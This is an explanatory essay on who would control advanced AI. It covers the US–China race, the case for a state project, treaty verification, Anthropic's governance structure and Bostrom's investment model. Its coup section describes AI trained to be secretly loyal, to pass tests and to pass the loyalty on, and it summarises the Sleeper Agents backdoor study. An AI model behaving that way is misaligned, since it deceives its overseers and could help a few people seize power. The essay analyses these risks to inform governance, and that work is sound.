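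Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each country would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and builds it only because it doubts the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, as the two companies did in the example at the beginning. A trust dilemma is easier to solve, because each country will voluntarily keep an agreement as long as it can check that the other is keeping it.

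This argument works only if both governments take the danger seriously enough. In Tan's example, a country that values AGI at 50 expects to gain 10 by deploying first, so it would break an agreement even if it trusted its rival completely. A government that is confident about alignment, or cares little about harm abroad, may also expect to gain by deploying first.

China's position is unclear. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese experts argued in September that winning the race would not protect anyone from AI's shared risks. In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the article may express only the journal's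 own view and does not call for a slowdown. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which suggests that Chinese developers, like American ones, want to automate AI research before anyone has solved alignment.

### The case for a state project, and the American lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the best-known argument for a state project. He expects superintelligence to determine which countries have military power, and fears that a dictatorship with it could rule permanently. He thinks China could catch up by stealing American research and quickly building power stations and data centres. He argues that only a government project could protect the research against a determined spy agency and put such a powerful weapon under a proper chain of command.

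He also expects a longer lead to allow more time for alignment. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that a healthy lead "gives us room to maneuver". Under his plan, the United States would race ahead first and could then, from a position of strength, offer China and others a share of the benefits in return for accepting international safety rules.

The plan depends on the project lengthening the American lead, and Forethought finds it unclear whether merging American developers would do so. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American work. China might respond by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. It might also merge its own developers, perhaps more quickly and efficiently than the United States could.

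The effect of merging American AI companies on the US lead over China depends partly on whether China merges its own. If both countries merge their companies, the one whose computing power was more scattered gains more. Suppose, as an invented example, that three American companies have 30 units of computing power each and five Chinese companies have 6 each. The best-equipped American developer then has five times as much as the best-equipped Chinese one. If only the United States merges its companies, the ratio rises to fifteen to one. If both countries do, it falls to three to one, a smaller American lead than before. If China's 30 units had instead been split equally between two companies, merging on both sides would have raised the ratio from two to one to three to one.

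Computing power is only one part of a lead, but the example shows why a bigger American project would not necessarily have a bigger lead. Forethought's best guess is that, given China's probable response, a merger would not significantly improve the United States' chance of reaching AGI first.

Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume China would let the United States finish. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting safety rules, or else disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses, which could be very difficult with a nuclear power. The plan depends on an American government that wants the safety rules, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

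Aschenbrenner's supporters have a fair reply to some of these objections. If China is going to race whatever the United States does, avoiding a national project will not prevent the race and may let China win it. Preventive attacks on nuclear powers are also rare, so the United States might well complete the project without being attacked. The case for a state project is therefore strongest if China is already racing and alignment takes only a year or two. If China is not yet racing, the project could prompt it to start.

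### Reaching and checking an agreement with China

The United States and China have begun talking about AI under the light-touch arrangement. In late September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

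Progress since then has been uneven. Within a week or so, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting adds little detail, as jacquesthibs points out.

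A declared bid for supremacy would probably make such talks harder, though it would not rule them out. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their long-range missiles while both were building them. But they reached the first such limits in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. If AI improves as quickly as Barnett and Scher expect, today's rivals will not have that long.

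A national project would make it easier for the United States to carry out an agreement between the governments, since there would be fewer developers to stop. Under the light-touch arrangement, Congress would probably have to pass a law binding every company, and some might challenge it in court. But the officials running a national project would have to agree to limit their own programme.

Private ownership does not prevent verification of a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, including American ones. State control can make cheating easier to hide. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then developed them on a huge scale through a state organisation called Biopreparat. That treaty had no inspection system, and inspections might have caught the cheating,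 but a military AI project would have the same reasons for secrecy.

Barnett and Scher want countries to agree early on measures that make secret AI development harder, such as tracking every AI chip and banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. But the leaders of a national project might want those hidden, fortified sites to protect it from spies and missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a data centre's code and report only whether it complied, so neither country would have to reveal its secrets. They describe the idea as speculative, and each side would have to trust the inspecting AI.

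Even reliable monitoring could cause trouble late in a race. Tan expects it to calm both sides while AGI is still far away, because each can see that the other is not about to finish. But a country that learned its rival was close might rush out an unsafe system rather than lose. Tan therefore recommends pairing verification with an agreement to share the benefits. A company could pay into such a scheme, but only governments could promise each other not to use the technology for military advantage.

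Cooperation on safety research could succeed even if the two countries never agreed on limits. Rendall and colleagues argue that such cooperation would make whoever built superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. American companies can publish much of their safety research today, and Chinese developers can use it. Before sharing its safety methods, a classified national project would have to decide which of them might also help China build more capable AI.

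## Who would hold power under each arrangement

Even if the United States avoided war, kept its AI under control and reached superintelligence first, someone would still have to decide what the AI did. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in, in which harmful values or rulers become permanent, as high for a national project and medium for the light-touch arrangement. Many people who want to keep several companies in the race consider this lower risk the best reason for doing so.

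### Forethought's case against a merger

Forethought argues that merging the Western developers into one project would concentrate power by removing rivals, reducing public access to strong AI and tying the project more closely to the government.

A merged project would escape the expert scrutiny that rival companies give one another. It would also lose a commercial reason to prove that its AI serves its users and not just its developers.

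Competition also widens access, because companies make money by selling better AI sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. Newspapers, opposition parties and foreign governments would then face an organisation with far better AI than their own.

Forethought expects AI developers to work closely with the US government under any arrangement. But the president can give much more attention to a single national project than to each of five companies. The project could draw on the government's other resources, the government could draw on the project's AI, and neither would be independent enough to restrain the other.

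Careful design could reduce these dangers. Congress might limit the project to basic training and safety testing, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Congress might also bar the project from lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in the media. But a later government could drop these rules, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses its customers. Forethought has seen no plan that it thinks comes close to being robust enough, and asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful.

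In a research note of December 2024, updated in March 2025, Forethought calls the overall effect of centralisation "very unclear". Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power without bringing large enough benefits elsewhere to make up for that.

This guess depends partly on how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. Forethought's researchers put the probability below 10 percent. Barnett and Scher think it is much higher, and on their estimate who commands the AI matters less. Forethought lists other ways it could be wrong, including that regulation might fail to restrain competing companies. It also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. A good version of either would need a competent government.

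### How a few people could seize power

The extreme case of concentrated power is a coup. In the Forethought study *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to try. They are considering AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

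A plot to seize power would be easiest if only a few people had access to the strongest systems. A chief executive could keep a new model inside the company and let only a few colleagues use it without restrictions, perhaps for a respectable reason. Anthropic's pause on general releases, for example, reduces misuse but also leaves the best systems with fewer people. In a company race, though, rivals usually release something similar within months. In a national project, officials could classify the model and deny Congress or the opposition access, and they would have no American competitor to end their advantage.

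The plotters could also train the AI to be secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve everyone. They might have the developer's AI systems train the next model to behave normally in tests and obey the plotters when it mattered. That model would help build its successors and could pass the loyalty on to them. Eventually the army, the police and government offices might all depend on AI that obeyed the same few people.

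Researchers have built simple versions of such a model. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes language models trained to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The triggers were crude and the researchers knew what to look for, so an inspector searching for an unknown loyalty in a much more capable system would have a harder job.

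If several companies develop AI, more outsiders have both the skill to find a secret loyalty in one company's AI and a reason to publicise it. The army can buy AI from more than one supplier, so that no single developer can corrupt all its systems. A national project might supply every agency with versions of the same model. It could employ several independent teams of inspectors, but the people under investigation might control the inspectors' careers and access.

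Finally, a plotter needs obedience. As Davidson and colleagues point out, even dictators today need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law. The country's Constitutional Court later partly credited citizens who resisted, and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

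The fewer people a plot needs, the more likely it is that all of them will go along with it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1 percent chance of refusing or raising the alarm, independently of the others. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that all of them go along is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90 percent.

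Company leaders depend on other people too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the board reversed its decision within days. The staff could have used the same power against a chief executive, but that power will shrink as AI takes over their work.

A national project would put the AI and the army under the same person, the president. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview about the research, discusses three routes to power: a military coup, a private group that builds its own AI-controlled armed forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle the checks on them. A chief executive who wanted to rule would have to build weapons in secret or hack the army's, and the state would still have its own forces. A president already commands the army and can give orders that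 look lawful. Without a national project, however, a president would still need AI from companies that might refuse. Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, though the government punished it for that.

A coup becomes lock-in only if nobody can undo it. Past dictatorships have fallen because the ruler died, supporters deserted, the people revolted or a foreign country won a war. AI soldiers and officials might never desert, and AI surveillance could catch a revolt early. A foreign country could still defeat the regime unless the regime's country had a decisive strategic advantage, which the national project is meant to gain. The better the project worked against China, the fewer outsiders could help Americans if someone took over the project. This is a strong reason to rate the national project's lock-in risk as high.

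### Why several companies might not spread power

Barnett and Scher accept that having several developers may make a seizure of power less likely, but they don't think it guarantees a wide distribution of power. The owners of a few companies could become enormously rich while AI made most other people's work less valuable. Competition among those companies would lower prices but would not give anyone else a share of the profits. Someone who wanted power could also use extortion, for example by threatening an attack that nobody could defend against, and this might work even for a group well behind the leader.

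Rivals also restrain a leader only while they are close behind, and AI that speeds up research could widen the gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies progress equally fast and one is two months ahead. The leader then builds AI that makes its research ten times faster. Its rival builds the same AI two months later, but by then the leader has made progress that would have taken 20 months at the old speed. The rival is still only two months behind, but the difference between their systems is ten times as large as before.

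Forethought thinks regulators could keep such a lead from becoming decisive. They could oversee how the leading company trains and uses its AI, or make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also require it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power counts improvements in training methods as well as chips. Selling the weights would narrow the gap, but it would also give thieves more places to steal them from. The sales would have to begin before the leader was powerful enough to resist the regulators.

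Barnett and Scher also give an argument for centralisation. Advanced AI could bring so much economic and military power that the government might have to centralise it to stay in control of society and keep its monopoly on violence. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, so anyone who expects companies to become stronger than the state has a reason to prefer a national project, provided that the state remains democratic.

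### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic began trading as a public company on 19 November 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the most detailed recent account of how an AI developer divides control. The filing describes several classes of shares, some of which carry votes but no right to profits. Two of those classes consist of one share each. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one of these shares, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds the other.

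| Who | What they control | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | Cannot manage the company or set its strategy, and employees may decide one of its four seats |
| The founders | 50.1% of general votes, which elect the other three directors | Cannot elect a majority of the board, and lose the 50.1% if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of general votes | Lose every general vote on which most founders agree |
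| Employees | Vote on a few matters, including a disputed board seat | Can decide the seat only if a board committee refers it to them |
| The board | Oversees the executives | Depends on the trust and the founders for its seats |

Anthropic tells investors that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The exception is when most of the founders cannot agree, in which case the founders' votes are divided in the same proportion as the public's, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders own only about a tenth of the company and have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, but the gifts will not reduce their joint vote.

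The trust elects four directors, a majority of the board, but it can be sure of only three, the same number as the founders elect. The fourth holds a "designated" seat. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of the employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report.

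Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report in KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that they will largely run the company as long as enough founders stay. After that, he expects the trust to run it, though he thinks the trustees look better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

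Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so no outsider can vote them out. The agreement that governs them is not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, Fortune (2026) reported in June. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

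If the chief executive wanted to release a dangerous model, the trust could not forbid it directly. It would have to persuade its directors to act or replace them, and the board could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That might take too long if the release was a day away. Frazier found no explicit requirement in the filing that such decisions go to the board, although the board has a safety and risk committee.

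OpenAI has a more direct check. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and the foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. But the chief executive or a deputy first decides whether a model is safe enough, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Legal power may also not be enough in practice, since OpenAI's old board dismissed Altman in 2023 and he was back in four days.

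These structures protect a company from impatient investors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against its stated mission, which makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors who delay a product for safety reasons. The structures give much less protection against insiders who conceal what they are doing, such as an executive who plants a secret loyalty in an AI model, because directors and trustees can act only on what they know.

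### Elections, courts and legislatures

The people in charge of a national project would answer to voters, at least indirectly. Congress could cut the project's funding or investigate it, and courts could block unlawful orders. These checks would give every American citizen some say, unlike the votes of Anthropic's trustees.

Secrecy could make democratic checks on a national project much weaker, because legislators cannot debate a programme they have never heard of and voters cannot punish a government for it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and even they were told very little. Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

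Elections may also come too late. In Gan's economic model, the takeoff period lasts 18 months when companies race. If a national project moved as fast, its takeoff could fit between two congressional elections. Courts can act faster in an emergency, but judges depend on officials to carry out their orders, and an executive with a loyal AI workforce would need fewer officials.

Elections, courts and legislatures can restrain companies as well. Congress can regulate an AI company and a court can order it to stop, and the company has no army to resist them with. In principle, the light-touch arrangement therefore has public checks in addition to the private ones from boards, rivals and customers. The public checks are weak now because Congress has set no limits on AI development and regulators cannot always see what a company is building. A national project would give up most of the private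 checks and would need much stronger public checks than today's.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, proposes to share control more widely without a state takeover. In his open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI under rules set by a host government, and people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them. The host government promises not to nationalise the companies or impose special taxes with the same effect.

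In one version, every share has the same claim on profits, but some carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company might reserve the shares with more votes for its founders and for citizens of countries that had accepted common rules for responsible AI. Rival countries could invest too, perhaps up to 20 percent each. Bostrom hopes that a Chinese investor with a stake in an American company would have less reason to race against it or support sabotage.

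To make a seizure harder, the company could put some of its data centres abroad. It could also give several countries cryptographic keys and build data centres that run only while enough of those countries keep sending approval. No single country could shut the company down, but two thirds of them might. An American government would probably see that as a threat to its security, so this seems one of the less realistic parts of the plan.

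The model's main protection against concentrated power is what Bostrom calls a dual veto. The company can refuse to build something the government wants, and the government can forbid something the company wants. In a national project, only the government has to agree. A government could also keep some control over the companies without owning them. Bostrom points out that private firms such as Lockheed Martin make most advanced American weapons, and that the state controls them through its purchases, security clearances and on-site inspectors. This partly answers the worry that private AI companies would become stronger than the state.

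Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer to the rest of the world. A US national project would give no ownership or influence to the 95.8 percent of people who live in other countries. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. If Americans shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For worldwide ownership of shares, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92.

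The difference is small, and both distributions are extremely unequal. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them. He argues that a national project would probably give them even less influence, and that assuming all Americans would have equal influence makes the project look more equal than it would be.

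Another weakness is that wide share ownership might spread AI's profits more equally without changing who controls the companies. Investors can now buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market, as Bostrom recommends, but those shares carry a claim on profits and almost no power. Bostrom says that ideally both profits and votes should be widely distributed, but founders who want to protect a mission from outside investors have a strong reason to keep the votes.

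The dual veto could also weaken if AI improves very quickly, which is when it would matter most. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow in that case, and suggests regular meetings between the company and senior officials, or government representatives inside the company. Officials and executives who work together that closely might stop checking each other. They might also agree on something that neither voters nor shareholders would accept.

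Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Much of Forethought's objection to a merger would also apply to his model if there were only one company, because there would be no domestic rival with the skill and motive to expose abuse. Competition among several companies would make it harder for any of them to pause.
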